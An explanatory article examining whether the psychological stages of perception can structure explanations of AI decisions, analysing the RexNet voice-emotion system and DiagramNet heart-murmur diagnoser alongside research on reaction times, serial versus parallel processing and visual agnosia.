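# Can the stages of human perception structure explanations of AI decisions?

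## What does it mean to explain an AI decision by stages of perception?

A staged explanation presents a decision by an artificial intelligence (AI) system as a sequence of steps, each feeding the next. The best-known design takes its steps from an introductory textbook account of perception, in which people select part of what reaches their senses, organise it, and interpret the result. Zhang and Lim (2022), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, applied this account to software that labels the emotion in a voice.

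In a recording like those used in the study, an actor reads the sentence "kids are talking by the door", and the software labels the voice "surprised". A coloured bar under the words marks the moments that most influenced the label. A short list compares the voice with a happy one, describing it as less shrill, with about the same speaking rate and number of pauses. A second audio player has the same actor reading the sentence happily, so a listener who expected "happy" can compare the two. In the textbook's terms, the bar corresponds to selecting, the vocal properties to organising, and the comparison with the other voice to interpreting.

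Zhang and Lim chose sound partly because the usual displays work badly for it. Researchers tend to explain audio software by colouring in a spectrogram, but few people can read these pictures of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time.

### Terms

*Categorisation* means assigning a thing to a kind, such as "cat" or "angry voice". *Recognition* means matching what one perceives to something stored in memory, as when someone identifies a voice on the phone as their sister's. People ordinarily use the two words interchangeably, and engineers call the voice software's job "emotion recognition" although the software is categorising voices under eight labels. Recognition can fail even when the senses work. Macmillan's *Basic Concepts of Sensation and Perception*, a chapter of a psychology textbook, gives the example of Heather Sellers, who has excellent eyesight and face blindness.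 Her eyes register a friend's face normally, but her brain has trouble organising and interpreting it.

Psychologists have two main accounts of how people categorise. In *prototype theory*, which Eleanor Rosch developed from 1973 onwards, a person keeps a summary of each category, something like its average member, and assigns a new case to the category whose summary it most resembles. In *exemplar theory*, a person remembers individual cases and assigns a new case to the category whose remembered cases have the greatest total similarity to it. If s(x, y) is the similarity between a new voice x and another voice y, a listener picks the category whose prototype p has the largest s(x, p) under prototype theory, and the category with the largest sum of s(x, e) over its stored examples e under exemplar theory.

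The difference between the two theories shows when a category has two distinct clusters. If surprise sounds like either a shriek or a quiet gasp, the average is a medium-loud voice that resembles neither. A new gasp then matches this prototype badly but matches the stored gasps very well. Zhang and Lim draw on both theories and add that people can imagine examples they have never encountered and tend to compare cases one property at a time. A property that has a name and is relevant to the category is a *cue*, such as loudness for anger or ear shape for cats.

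*Bottom-up evidence* is information that comes from the stimulus itself, such as a voice's wide pitch range. *Top-down influence* is the effect of knowledge, context, language or expectation on how a person processes the stimulus. For example, a listener who knows that the speaker has just walked into her own surprise party may hear surprise in a voice that would otherwise sound happy. Perception involves both, according to the open textbook *Sensation and Perception*. This gives some reason to doubt any scheme that runs only from stimulus to meaning.

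A *saliency map* is an explanation that shows which parts of an input counted most towards a model's output. The coloured bar is an example. It doesn't show why those parts mattered. Zhang and Lim point out that a saliency map for emotions in faces may highlight the eyes whatever the emotion, so it does little to explain why the model chose a particular one. A *contrastive explanation* explains why the model chose one outcome rather than another, here surprised rather than happy. A *counterfactual example* is a version of the input changed just enough for the model to label it differently.

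Zhang and Lim note that researchers often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations. A contrastive explanation is an answer, and a counterfactual example is an object, such as a sound one can play, that may help to give that answer. The happy recording above is only a stand-in for a counterfactual example, because an actor's second reading will differ from the first in more ways than the change of label requires.

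An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes how the model reached its output. It is *plausible* if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. If every clip of surprised speech in the training data came from one studio session with a faint background hum, the software might learn to identify surprise by the hum. An explanation reading "fast speech, wide pitch range" would then convince most listeners but be unfaithful.

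### Three ways of dividing perception

Zhang and Lim illustrate the textbook scheme with the example of seeing a cat. The viewer first *selects* part of what she sees, such as the face, by attending to it. She then *organises* the chosen regions into meaningful cues, such as ears, eyes and nose. The last stage, in which she *interprets* the cues, has the most steps. She recalls the concepts of cat and dog along with the ears and noses that go with each, judges cue by cue which animal is closer, and chooses the category with the smallest difference.

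Courses on perception teach a longer chain, which Smore's *Our Senses Around Us*, a student page, credits to the psychologist E. Bruce Goldstein. Course notes such as Knowt's *PSY 4415* list seven steps. An object in the world (the distal stimulus) produces a pattern on the receptors (the proximal stimulus). The receptors convert its energy into electrical signals, which networks of neurons then transform. Next come perception, in the narrow sense of becoming aware of something, recognition of what it is, and action. Knowledge influences the whole chain. Another set of notes, Knowt's *PSY3108*, describes the process as continuous and interactive. It also distinguishes recognition from awareness, since a person can hear a sound without knowing what it is.

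Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects the mind, divide vision into levels based on patients who can do some visual tasks but not others. Low-level vision judges simple features such as length. Mid-level vision groups features into shapes and separates a figure from its background. High-level vision identifies objects and their meaning. Some accounts divide this last level into matching a shape to a stored description and attaching meaning to the match.

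The schemes do not line up, as the case of the cat shows.

| What happens | Select, organise, interpret | Longer textbook chain | Levels of vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light reaches the eye and becomes nerve signals | left out | distal stimulus, proximal stimulus, receptor processes | left out |
| Attention settles on the face | select | no step of its own | no level of its own |
| Edges and lengths register | no step of its own | neural processing | low |
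| Edges group into outlines | organise | neural processing | mid |
| Two of the outlines count as ears | organise | recognition | high |
| The animal counts as a cat | interpret | recognition | high |
| The viewer reaches out to stroke it | left out | action | left out |

The row about ears causes the most difficulty for explanations built on these schemes. Calling an outline an ear already categorises it, so an explanation that lists "pointed ears" as an organised cue, ready for interpretation, already includes some interpretation. Some vocal cues avoid this problem because a program can calculate them directly from the recording, such as loudness or speaking rate. For others, such as "questioning" or "nasally", Zhang and Lim would have people annotate the clips and train a model on their judgements.

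### Where select, organise, interpret comes from

Zhang and Lim cite only one work for their account of the perceptual process, *Perceptual Processing*, which Edward Carterette and Morton Friedman edited in 1978. This ninth volume of the *Handbook of Perception* is an odd source for a three-stage theory. Its ten chapters are grouped into parts on attention and selection, on pattern processing, and on illusions and disorders, and no such theory appears in the chapter titles. The chapter on pattern recognition covers at least six approaches, including template theories, feature theories and prototypes. The chapter on reading has a section on parallel versus serial processing, an issue that has to be treated as settled in order to describe perception as a fixed sequence of steps.

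The wording predates the handbook. *Communication Theories* (Severin and Tankard, 1979), a textbook for students entering journalism and advertising, quotes a 1964 definition by Bernard Berelson and Gary Steiner, in which people "select, organize and interpret sensory stimulation" into a coherent picture of the world. Berelson and Steiner's book compiled 1,045 findings from across the behavioural sciences, according to *Review of Human Behavior* (1967).

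Severin and Tankard also report experiments, but these test how much people's habits, needs and attitudes affect what they see. In one from 1957, J. W. Bagby showed each of a viewer's eyes a different picture, such as a baseball scene and a bullfight. The Mexican scene dominated in 89 of 120 trials with Mexican viewers, and the American scene dominated in 101 of 120 trials with American viewers. Bagby had only the viewers' descriptions, so some of the effect may come from what they chose to report. Taken at face value, though, the result is hard to reconcile with a strict sequence of stages, because familiarity with a scene's meaning seems to have influenced which scene a viewer selected in the first place.

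Later textbooks repeat the three steps but credit them differently. *Communication and Perception* cites Wertz, whose 1982 article *The Findings and Value of a Descriptive Approach To Everyday Perceptual Process* appeared in a journal of phenomenological psychology. Researchers in that tradition ask people to describe their perceptual experience without experimental constraints, according to the textbook *Approaches to Studying Sensation and Perception*. Such descriptions can suggest stages, but they are a poor way to find out whether one stage finishes before another starts.

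The textbooks don't keep to a strict order either. In *Communication and Perception*, expectations already influence what people select, so someone waiting for a parcel notices the slightest noise of a truck. Macmillan's *The Perception Process* numbers the steps from one to three but describes interpretation as feeding back into organisation. The texts also list different stages. *Human Information Processing*, an encyclopedia entry, lists selection, interpretation and retention, while *Perception* (2014), an unsigned teaching text, separates five stages "for convenience of discussion".

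The three-stage scheme of "select, organise, interpret" looks like a teaching device. Textbooks seem to have taken this convenient definition from a compendium and added new citations, with no apparent experiment behind the sequence itself.

The general idea of perceptual stages has a better scholarly basis than the textbook triple. Information-processing psychology, which *Approaches to Studying Sensation and Perception* traces to Ulric Neisser's work of 1967, treats perception as a series of stages that influence one another. For voices, Zhang and Lim also point to a model by Sonja Kotz and colleagues, in which listeners extract acoustic features, detect meaningful relations among them, and relate the resulting patterns to what they remember about emotion. This model resembles the voice software more closely than the textbook triple does, and it is specific enough to test.

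### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Zhang and Lim argue that explanations should be meaningful to people and that an AI system should "think" in a human-like way to earn trust. These are different demands, and they rest on three claims that need different evidence.

- The machine works in these stages. An AI system that nobody designed for the purpose still passes through something like selecting, organising and interpreting on its way to an answer.
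- A machine can be built to work in these stages. Engineers can impose the steps on purpose, using cues that people would recognise, and end up with a system worth using.
- People understand explanations best in this form, whatever happened inside the machine.

Suppose a voice network is trained only on clips and labels, and researchers then find that its early layers pick out the important moments, its middle layers encode pitch range and speaking rate, and its last layers combine the two into a label. The claim about how the machine works would then be true. The claim about building could still be false, because the stages arose in training without anyone specifying them, and engineers who try to dictate the cues may fail. Accuracy may collapse, or the "loudness" score may start to carry information about who is speaking, a fault researchers call *leakage*. Listeners may also learn nothing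 useful from a description of the stages and do best with the contrasting voice alone.

Or suppose the engineers succeed in building software that calculates six vocal cues and passes only those six numbers to the part that chooses the label. A staged explanation of this software can be faithful, because the software actually follows those steps. But it does not explain the ordinary network that a call centre already runs, which may get from spectrogram to label without using any cues that people could name. The explanation may not suit listeners either. One participant in Zhang and Lim's interviews found the pattern of cues too abstract for comparing voices and preferred the clips.

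The claim about people can also hold without the others. For example, the label might come from a network with no discernible stages, every attempt to build a staged one might have failed, and a separate program might write three steps afterwards. Listeners might still follow the steps easily and even become better judges of voices. That could be good enough for someone practising a foreign language, but it would be worse than no explanation for an engineer trying to find out why the software reacts to a studio hum.

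Zhang and Lim's system, RexNet, is mainly relevant to the claim about building, which it supports only in part. It has modules that correspond to the stages, but it makes an initial guess at the emotion before it works out any cues. It uses that guess to select the moments it highlights, and passes a numerical trace of the guess to the module that chooses the final label. Something like interpreting therefore comes before selecting, and the final label does not depend on the cues alone.

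Zhang and Lim's evidence for the claim about people is suggestive. They interviewed 14 participants, some of whom judged a voice by its shrillness or flatness without being shown an explanation. One imagined a neutral voice for comparison. So people do use cues and contrasts unprompted. It is unclear whether they need them in the order select, organise, interpret, because the larger experiment that followed varied which parts of an explanation people saw but did not test their order. Two interview participants also heard surprise in a rising, questioning tone, one of them on the last word of the sentence, but RexNet had no cue for changes in tone.

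## How does a staged explanation system work, step by step?

RexNet, short for Relatable Explanation Network, was the first full attempt to turn the perceptual stages of selecting, organising and interpreting into working software. Zhang and Lim built it from several neural networks and a few fixed formulas. Some parts produce the emotion label, some only the explanation, and some both, so it helps to follow a single recording through them.

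### The first guess

RexNet pads or trims the recording to three seconds and turns it into a spectrogram with 128 frequency bands. A convolutional neural network, which engineers use mainly for images, scans the spectrogram for patterns and gives the recording a score for each of eight emotions: neutral, calm, happy, fearful, surprised, sad, disgusted and angry. The emotion with the highest score is RexNet's initial prediction.

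RexNet also keeps the *embedding*, the list of numbers from which the network computed those scores. It summarises the features of the recording that the network uses, whether or not people have names for them, so it could reflect the speaker's pitch range or a hum in the studio.

An ordinary classifier would stop here. Zhang and Lim trained one with the same design to compare with the full system.

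### Selecting the important moments

RexNet finds the important moments by working backwards from its first guess. It uses Grad-CAM, a common method of making saliency maps, which estimates how much each region of the spectrogram raised the score for a given emotion. Each region therefore has one importance for "surprised" and another for "happy", both between 0 and 1. RexNet combines the two:

contrastive importance = (1 − importance for the other emotion) × importance for this emotion

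Suppose the word "talking" has an importance of 0.8 for surprised and 0.9 for happy. Its contrastive importance is (1 − 0.9) × 0.8 = 0.08, so it almost disappears from the display. If "door" has an importance of 0.6 for surprised and 0.1 for happy, its contrastive importance is (1 − 0.1) × 0.6 = 0.54. The listener sees "door" highlighted, even though "talking" did more to raise the score for surprised.

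Earlier methods subtracted one importance from the other, which would give −0.1 and 0.5 here. Zhang and Lim multiplied instead, to keep a little of what matters for both emotions. As a side effect, a region with an importance of 0.5 for both emotions scores 0.25, while one with 0.9 for both scores only 0.09, although neither helps to tell the emotions apart.

RexNet can also explain why the voice is surprised rather than anything else. It averages the discount (the part in brackets) over the seven other emotions, then adds up the importance of all frequencies at each moment to produce the coloured bar under the words.

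Zhang and Lim tested the maps by removing the parts of the spectrogram that each map marked as most important. Accuracy fell by 14.9% with ordinary saliency maps and by 13.7% with contrastive ones. The smaller drop makes sense, since contrastive maps leave out regions that matter for every emotion. But Zhang and Lim give no figure for removing parts at random, so it's hard to say how much of the drop comes from losing important moments and how much from damaging the recording.

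### Measuring the cues

RexNet describes the voice with six cues. Zhang and Lim took these from research on vocal emotion by psychologists Patrik Juslin and Petri Laukka, leaving out cues that most people couldn't relate to, such as formant frequency.

| Cue | How RexNet calculates it |
|---|---|
| Shrillness | share of the sound energy above 500 Hz |
| Loudness | average amplitude |
| Average pitch | average fundamental frequency |
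| Pitch range | standard deviation of the fundamental frequency |
| Speaking rate | 1 divided by the length of the utterance |
| Proportion of pauses | length of the pauses divided by the length of the utterance |

This step uses fixed formulas, so it involves no training, and anyone with the recording can repeat the calculation. That makes it the easiest part of the explanation to check. Some of the formulas are rough, though. The one for speaking rate works only because every sentence in the dataset has the same number of syllables. For pitch, RexNet takes the strongest frequency band as the fundamental frequency, but an overtone can be stronger than the fundamental.

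The measurements also depend on the first guess, so evidence that seems purely bottom-up is partly shaped from the top down. For example, RexNet calculates pitch range only from the moments that the saliency map marks as important. If the first guess changed from happy to sad, the map could mark different moments, and the same recording could have a different pitch range.

### Producing a comparison voice

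Zhang and Lim argue that a listener who wonders why a voice is surprised rather than happy can compare it more easily with a happy recording if only the emotion differs. In most other happy recordings, the speaker and the words would probably differ too. Suppose we could measure how different two voices are, and a recording is 5 units from one stranger's surprised voice and 6 units from another stranger's happy voice, which are hard to tell apart as distances. If 4 units of each come from differences in speaker and wording, removing those differences leaves distances of 1 and 2, so the happy voice is twice as far away as the surprised one.

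RexNet therefore includes StarGAN-VC, a network that generates speech. It takes the recording and a target emotion, and is trained to produce the same sentence in the same person's voice with the new emotion. During training, a classifier checks whether the result has the target emotion, and another network classifies speech as real or generated. The generator must also be able to convert its output back into something close to the original, which makes it less likely to change the words or the speaker.

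A classifier assigned the intended emotion to only 30.7% of the generated voices, compared with 12.5% by chance. It identified the correct actor for 60.2%, compared with 4.2% by chance. A counterfactual example has to receive a different label, so about seven in ten of these voices failed as counterfactuals for their intended emotion.

Zhang and Lim judged the generated voices too weak for people to use. In their user studies, they replaced them with real recordings from the dataset of the same actor reading the same sentence with another emotion. A call centre has no recording of a customer making the same complaint happily, so a system there would need to generate voices that people can use.

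Such generators have improved. *Causal Prosody Mediation for Text-to-Speech* (2026) describes a model that took one neutral recording and produced neutral, happy and sad versions in the same voice. The happy version had a higher and more varied pitch, the sad version was lower, flatter and slower, and listeners identified the emotions correctly. The demonstration was small, and the model's attempts at disgust sometimes sounded angry, but the results suggest that poor speech generation is no longer a strong objection to explanations of this kind.

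### Comparing the cues and choosing the label

RexNet now has cues for the recording and for a comparison voice, and it subtracts one set from the other. It repeats this for the other emotions. A small network then predicts the final label from the cue differences and the first network's embeddings of the voices.

RexNet produces the explanation's comparison words, such as "higher" or "lower", last. It traces the final label back to the six cue differences to estimate how much each contributed, then weights the differences by these contributions. Another small network takes the weighted differences and the embeddings, and classifies the recording on each cue as lower than the comparison voice, similar to it or higher. RexNet therefore uses the label to work out the line "lower shrillness than happy", even though the line reads like a reason for the label.

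RexNet got 71.9% of these relations right. The correct answers for every recording were the typical differences between emotions across the whole dataset. To find these, Zhang and Lim compared each pair of emotions, allowing for differences between actors, and recorded whether each cue was typically higher or lower, or "similar" if they found no statistically significant difference. Angry voices, for example, were typically shriller, louder and slower than happy ones and had more pauses, with a similar average pitch and pitch range.

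If one actor goes quiet when angry, an accurate description of that recording would be marked wrong. RexNet could also score well without relying on the measured cues. Since the network receives the embeddings, it could recognise that one voice is angry and the other happy, then give the usual differences, which would be a form of leakage. The 71.9% figure therefore measures how often RexNet describes the typical difference between two emotions, and is much weaker evidence that it describes the two voices a listener hears.

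### How accurate is RexNet?

The plain network labelled 75.7% of the test recordings correctly. RexNet's first guess was correct for 79.5% of them, and its final label for 78.5%. Zhang and Lim weren't surprised that the final label was slightly less accurate than the first guess, since making a system interpretable often reduces its accuracy.

Zhang and Lim base their case for RexNet partly on its improvement over the plain network. The same system makes the decision and explains it, and training all the parts together seems to have improved the first guess. NUS Computing's *Explainable AI gets more human-centric* (2022), an article from the university where Zhang and Lim worked, reports Lim's view that a machine is wiser the more it thinks like a human. The article also describes the 75.7% as the accuracy of state-of-the-art techniques, but it is the accuracy of Zhang and Lim's own plain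 network, which is fairly small. Lim says in the article that the explanations are "coherent and consistent with one another", although he and Zhang acknowledge in their paper that some inconsistencies remained.

The reported size of the dataset is also in doubt. Zhang and Lim say it has 7,356 audio clips of 24 actors reading sentences with eight emotions. Livingstone and Russo (2018) explain in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)* that this number counts every performance three times, as video with sound, as silent video and as sound alone. It also includes songs, which leave out surprise and disgust. Each actor recorded 60 spoken performances, or 1,440 in total.

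If Zhang and Lim used only those recordings, their 20% test set had 288. The improvement from 75.7% to 79.5% would be about 11 recordings, which could easily be due to chance, and the difference between RexNet's initial prediction and its final label would be about three. They report no margins of error.

The test may also have been easy. Every actor performed each version of a sentence twice, so if the split was random, many test recordings closely resembled recordings in the training data. This may help explain why RexNet did better than people. When Livingstone and Russo asked listeners to identify the emotion from speech alone, the listeners matched the actor's intention 58% of the time for normal expressions and 67% for strong ones. Unlike these listeners, RexNet had learned from labelled examples, probably of the same actors.

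### The order of the computation and the order of the story

RexNet's parts correspond to the textbook stages, but they don't run in the textbook order. Its online demo, *Relatable Explanations*, shows them in a third order.

| What RexNet computes, in order | Textbook stage | Place on the demo screen |
|---|---|---|
| A first guess from the whole spectrogram | interpret | not shown |
| The moments that mattered for the guess | select | last |
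| The cues of the recording | organise | not shown |
| A comparison voice and its cues | interpret | second |
| The final label | interpret | first |
| Which cues are higher, similar or lower | interpret | third |

The order on the screen does no harm, because people often want the answer before the reasons, and a listener can look at the parts of the display in any order.

The order of computation is a bigger problem for the claim that RexNet works in perceptual stages. In the textbook account, people attend to part of what they see or hear and interpret only that part. RexNet's first network makes a guess from the whole spectrogram, and RexNet then works out which moments mattered. The coloured bar may still accurately show what influenced the first guess, but it would be misleading to describe it as the material from which RexNet made its decision.

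The embeddings cause a further problem because they let the final label depend on information that isn't in the cues. If the first network has learned to identify surprise by a studio hum, it passes information about the hum on in the embedding, while the explanation mentions only cues such as pitch and speaking rate. An engineer who trusted the explanation might record calmer, slower examples of surprise to see whether the label changes, and it might not.

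The obvious way to test how much RexNet relies on this route is to remove the embeddings and measure how accurate the final label is with the cues alone. Zhang and Lim don't report that test, but they did try replacing the generated voices with real recordings. The final label was correct 77.4% of the time with the real recordings and 78.5% with the generated voices. If the label depended heavily on the comparison with another voice, replacing the mostly unsuccessful generated voices with real ones should have improved accuracy. The result suggests, but doesn't prove, that the final label depends mainly on the embeddings.

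RexNet's explanations can still be useful, because the cues are real properties of the voice and the comparison recordings let people hear a difference for themselves. But RexNet's actual process is roughly to predict the emotion, search for the moments that led to the prediction, compare the voice with alternatives, and combine that comparison with the original prediction.

### A later system that guesses and checks

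DiagramNet, a later system from Lim's laboratory, explicitly follows this pattern to diagnose heart disease from the sound of a heartbeat. Lim, Cahaly and colleagues (2023, *Diagrammatization*) based its steps on the philosopher Charles Peirce's account of how people find explanations: observe something, think of possible causes, check how well each cause fits, and settle on the best. They compare DiagramNet's first guess to fast, intuitive thinking and the later checking to slow, deliberate thinking.

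Doctors often draw a heart murmur, an abnormal sound between heartbeats, as a simple shape that shows how its loudness changes. In aortic stenosis, where a valve has become stiff and narrow, the murmur gets louder and then quieter, so the shape looks like a diamond. In mitral regurgitation, where a valve leaks, the murmur's loudness stays about the same.

DiagramNet first locates the murmur and predicts an initial diagnosis. For each possible diagnosis, it then fits the corresponding shape to the murmur as closely as possible and measures the remaining misfit. A small network makes a second diagnosis from these misfits and the phase of the heartbeat in which the murmur occurs. Finally, DiagramNet combines the two diagnoses.

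Lim and colleagues report the accuracy at each point, which makes DiagramNet more informative than RexNet about what the explanation contributes:

| Diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain network | 86.0% |
| DiagramNet's first guess | 95.9% |
| DiagramNet's diagnosis from the shapes and the phase | 84.8% |
| DiagramNet's final diagnosis | 96.8% |

DiagramNet shows the doctor the shapes as its explanation, but the diagnosis based on them is the least accurate of the four. The system is already right 95.9% of the time before it fits any shapes, so most of its accuracy comes from a step that the drawing doesn't explain. The checking adds 0.9 percentage points.

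Even the 84.8% depends on the first guess. The shape for mitral stenosis, a narrowing of another valve, is so flexible that it also fits the murmurs of mitral valve prolapse, in which a valve bulges backwards. The phase of the heartbeat can separate the two, because the murmur occurs while the heart is filling in mitral stenosis and while it is contracting in prolapse. But DiagramNet sets the phase from its first guess instead of measuring it. If the guess was mitral stenosis, it sets the phase to filling, and otherwise to contraction. Lim and colleagues explain one case of prolapse by saying that the murmur occurs during contraction and so can't be mitral stenosis. For DiagramNet, this reason is circular, because it only restates that the first guess wasn't mitral stenosis.

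In the same case, according to Lim and colleagues' own figures, the diamond for aortic stenosis fits better than the shapes for prolapse and mitral stenosis, with a misfit of 2.5 compared with 3.3 for each of the other two, yet they write that those two fit best. DiagramNet still correctly answered prolapse, so it can't simply have chosen the shape with the best fit.

Training a network on an extra task that makes sense to people can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on how the network has to perform the task. Lim and colleagues tested several networks simpler than DiagramNet. One that learned to mark the murmur in the recording as well as diagnose it reached 91.7% accuracy, without any shapes or checking. Accuracy fell to 83.2% when a network had to state the start and end of the murmur as numbers, and to 74.3% when one had to predict the measurements of the shape.

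The researchers had also marked the murmurs by hand, which gave these networks information that the plain one didn't receive. That extra information is a simpler explanation for much of the improvement than the idea that DiagramNet thinks more like a doctor. It may also explain much of RexNet's improvement, but Zhang and Lim didn't test RexNet's parts separately.

### Explaining a decision after it has been made

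*Beyond saliency* (Nasr, Ren and Johnson, 2025), which cites RexNet, instead keeps the ordinary network and adds the stages afterwards. The process starts once the network has labelled the emotion in a voice. A saliency map is used to find the five most important stretches of the recording, each 0.15 seconds long, and cues such as loudness, shrillness and pitch are measured in those stretches. The cues don't affect the label, so adding them can't make the network less accurate.

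In recordings that the network correctly labelled as angry, the important stretches had an average loudness of 2.03 sones (a unit of perceived loudness), compared with 0.19 in sad recordings. Because angry speech is generally louder, Nasr and colleagues also compared the important stretches with the whole recording. For angry voices, the important stretches were 0.43 sones louder, as the researchers expected, but their average pitch was 2.55 semitones lower, although anger usually raises pitch.

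The loudness result fits the idea that the network responds to loud moments in angry speech, but it doesn't establish that loudness causes the response, since those moments may also have a harsher tone or clearer consonants. From this kind of explanation, a listener can learn what the important moments sound like, but not which of their properties the network used.

Newer systems can write out their reasoning in ordinary language. *EmotionThinker* (2026) describes one that learned from sample explanations by GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. GPT-4o received the correct emotion and a description of the voice's cues. Its instructions were to pretend not to know the emotion, to reason step by step "like a human listener", and not to begin by naming the emotion.

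The resulting explanations move from cues to emotion, although GPT-4o had the emotion label from the start. A system trained on them will also tend to mention the cues first. It may use those cues to reach the label, or it may recognise the emotion directly from the sound and then write down the cues that usually go with it, and the text could be the same either way.

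## Are the stages of human perception separate?

RexNet predicts the emotion first and computes the cues afterwards. This differs from human listening only if people select, organise and interpret in that order. Psychologists can't observe these stages directly, so they infer them, mostly from how long people take to do a task and which abilities they lose after brain damage.

### Measuring stages by reaction time

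In the 1860s the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders tried to time single mental steps by subtracting the response time in one task from that in another. In his simplest task, people responded as soon as any signal appeared. In a discrimination task, they responded to one signal and ignored others, so they also had to tell the signals apart. In a choice task, every signal had its own response, so they had to pick a response as well. If the three tasks take 200, 240 and 290 milliseconds (ms), subtraction gives 40 ms for telling the signals apart and 50 ms for picking a response.

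Crump Lab's *Information Processing*, a chapter of an open textbook, compares this view of the mind to a crayon factory, where one machine heats the wax, another colours it and others mould and wrap it. In the factory, subtraction means taking out the colouring machine to find how long colouring takes. This works only if the other machines run exactly as before, and people may well prepare differently for an easier task. According to Sanders, in *Reaction Processes*, psychologists realised in the late 1960s that nobody had seriously tested Donders's hypothesis in an experiment.

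In 1969 the psychologist Saul Sternberg proposed the *additive-factors method*. The experimenter makes a task harder in two ways, first separately and then together, and checks whether the combined delay equals the sum of the separate delays. The method doesn't require removing any steps from the task.

Suppose a woman takes 500 ms to press one key for a cat or another for a dog. Blurring the photo adds 80 ms, and making her cross her hands on the keys adds 60 ms. If blur slows only the stage in which she works out what the photo shows, and crossed hands slow only a later stage in which she makes the response, both together should take 500 + 80 + 60 = 640 ms. If both burden the same process, each may make the other worse, and the total might be 700 ms. The *interaction* is whatever simple addition leaves unexplained:

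interaction = time with both − time with blur only − time with crossed hands only + time with neither

This gives 640 − 580 − 560 + 500 = 0 for separate stages and 700 − 580 − 560 + 500 = 60 for the shared process.

*The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* (Sternberg, 2013) describes an experiment in which 20 people named the colour of a printed word. The word named the same colour, named a different one, or was neutral. The experimenters also varied the colour from pale to vivid in five steps. Pale colours and conflicting words each slowed people down, and the two delays added up almost exactly. This fits a stage of working out the colour followed by a stage of retrieving and saying its name.

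Experiments on reading single characters have given similar results. Dimming a character and degrading its shape both slow people down, and the two delays tend to add together. If this additivity means there are two stages, both belong to what most textbooks would treat as early vision. Reaction times can therefore indicate boundaries within perception that the scheme of select, organise, interpret does not include.

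Sternberg also clarifies the often misunderstood term "stage", which means a period of time given to one kind of operation. A stage needn't have its own place in the brain. For example, a reader might take a smudged letter for an "o", then see the rest of the word and change it to an "a". The correction can be a separate stage that reuses the machinery for perceiving letters. So evidence that knowledge changes what people see doesn't by itself refute the existence of stages, but it does count against the view that each stage happens once and later stages never revise the results of earlier ones.

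### Processes that overlap

An additive result is weaker evidence of separate stages than it looks. In 1979 James McClelland described a *cascade model*, in which every process runs continuously and passes on partial results as it gets them. *Reading Aloud*, a paper on how people pronounce words, compares this to water running down a flight of stairs. If perception worked this way, a viewer would start deciding between cat and dog while still making out the ears.

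McClelland showed that delays should add up in this model too, provided that each factor slows a different process. Roughly, each process contributes its own lag to the output, and the lags add even though the processes overlap. Factors that slow the same process tend to interact, as they do with strict stages. The 640 ms in the example would therefore fit a cascade as well as a sequence.

Sternberg accepts that additivity supports stages without proving them. But he points out that the alternatives that produce additive delays still need distinct processes, each affected by its own factor. They leave open only whether one process finishes before the next begins. Stafford and Gurney claimed to have simulated the additive delays in their colour-naming data with one process. Sternberg replied that their simulated delays weren't additive. The extra time for a conflicting word, compared with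 a neutral one, ranged from 1.00 to 1.77 units across the five levels of colour, but additivity requires it to stay the same.

Whether the processes overlap matters a lot for a staged explanation. "The ears are pointed, so it is a cat" describes someone who finished judging the ears before considering whether the animal was a cat. Reaction times are decent evidence that perception has distinct parts, but much weaker evidence that one part finishes before the next begins.

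The same difficulty arises when people have several things to process. *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (Townsend, 1990) describes serial processing as handling one thing after another without overlap, and parallel processing as handling several things at the same time, even if they finish at different times. In a 1966 experiment, Sternberg had people hold a short list in memory and decide whether an item was on it. Their reaction times rose in a straight line with the length of the list, which he took as a sign that people check the items one by one.

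The table shows why that doesn't follow. It gives the average time in milliseconds to process all the items when a single item takes 40 ms on average. The figures assume that an item's chance of finishing in the next moment doesn't depend on how long it has already taken.

| Items | One at a time | All at once, each at full speed | All at once, sharing a fixed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
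| 2 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| 3 | 120 | 73 | 120 |
| 4 | 160 | 83 | 160 |

When items are processed in parallel at full speed, total time still rises with the number of items, because more items mean a greater chance that one of them is slow. But each added item increases the total by less, so Sternberg's straight line ruled out this kind of parallel processing. It couldn't rule out the kind in the last column, where four items each start at a quarter of full speed and the remaining ones speed up whenever one finishes. The average total times for that kind are identical to those for processing one item at a time.

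Townsend and others proved in the 1970s that wide classes of serial and parallel models can mimic each other. In 1990, Townsend complained that researchers were still treating response times that rise in a straight line with the number of items as evidence of serial processing. A flat line is more informative, because it is hard to explain how someone working through items one by one could handle four as fast as one.

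Interactions can also help show how processes are arranged. Suppose two processes run in parallel for 300 of the woman's 500 ms, and she can't respond until both have finished. One difficulty lengthens the first process to 380 ms, and another lengthens the second to 360 ms. With both difficulties, the slower process takes 380 ms, so the total is 580 ms and the interaction is −60 ms. Townsend reports a proof that independent parallel processes produce negative interactions when all of them must finish. If the response needs only the faster of the two, the interaction is positive, so the 700 ms in the earlier example might come from a race between two processes rather than a shared process.

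Two decades later, in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011) still called serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart". They advise researchers to consider together whether processing stops early, whether the processes affect each other and how much capacity there is.

Researchers can use recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) to study what happens before a person responds. In *The Discovery of Processing Stages*, Anderson, Zhang and colleagues (2016) developed a way to estimate the number and length of stages from EEG and applied it to a memory task. *Resolving the time course of visual and auditory object categorization* describes an experiment in which researchers tried to identify from EEG what a person was looking at. They could distinguish individual objects starting 75 ms after a picture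 appeared and categories starting at 135 ms. Both remained distinguishable until 800 ms.

That is good evidence for a rough order from visual detail to category. One would also expect it from a cascade, since the two kinds of information overlapped for 665 ms. Researchers could read a category from the EEG at 135 ms, but that doesn't show that the person was already using the category.

### Evidence from brain damage

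Some people with good eyesight, normal language and a sound general intellect can't recognise things by sight, a condition called *visual agnosia*. *From Action to Cognition* recounts that the German neurologist Heinrich Lissauer described it in 1890 as a breakdown at one of two stages. Patients with *apperceptive* agnosia fail to form a proper percept of the object, while those with *associative* agnosia form the percept but can't get from it to the object's meaning. Clinicians have traditionally distinguished the two by having patients copy a drawing or match two shapes. Someone who copies a drawing of an anchor well but has no idea what it is seems to have completed the earlier stage and failed at the later one.

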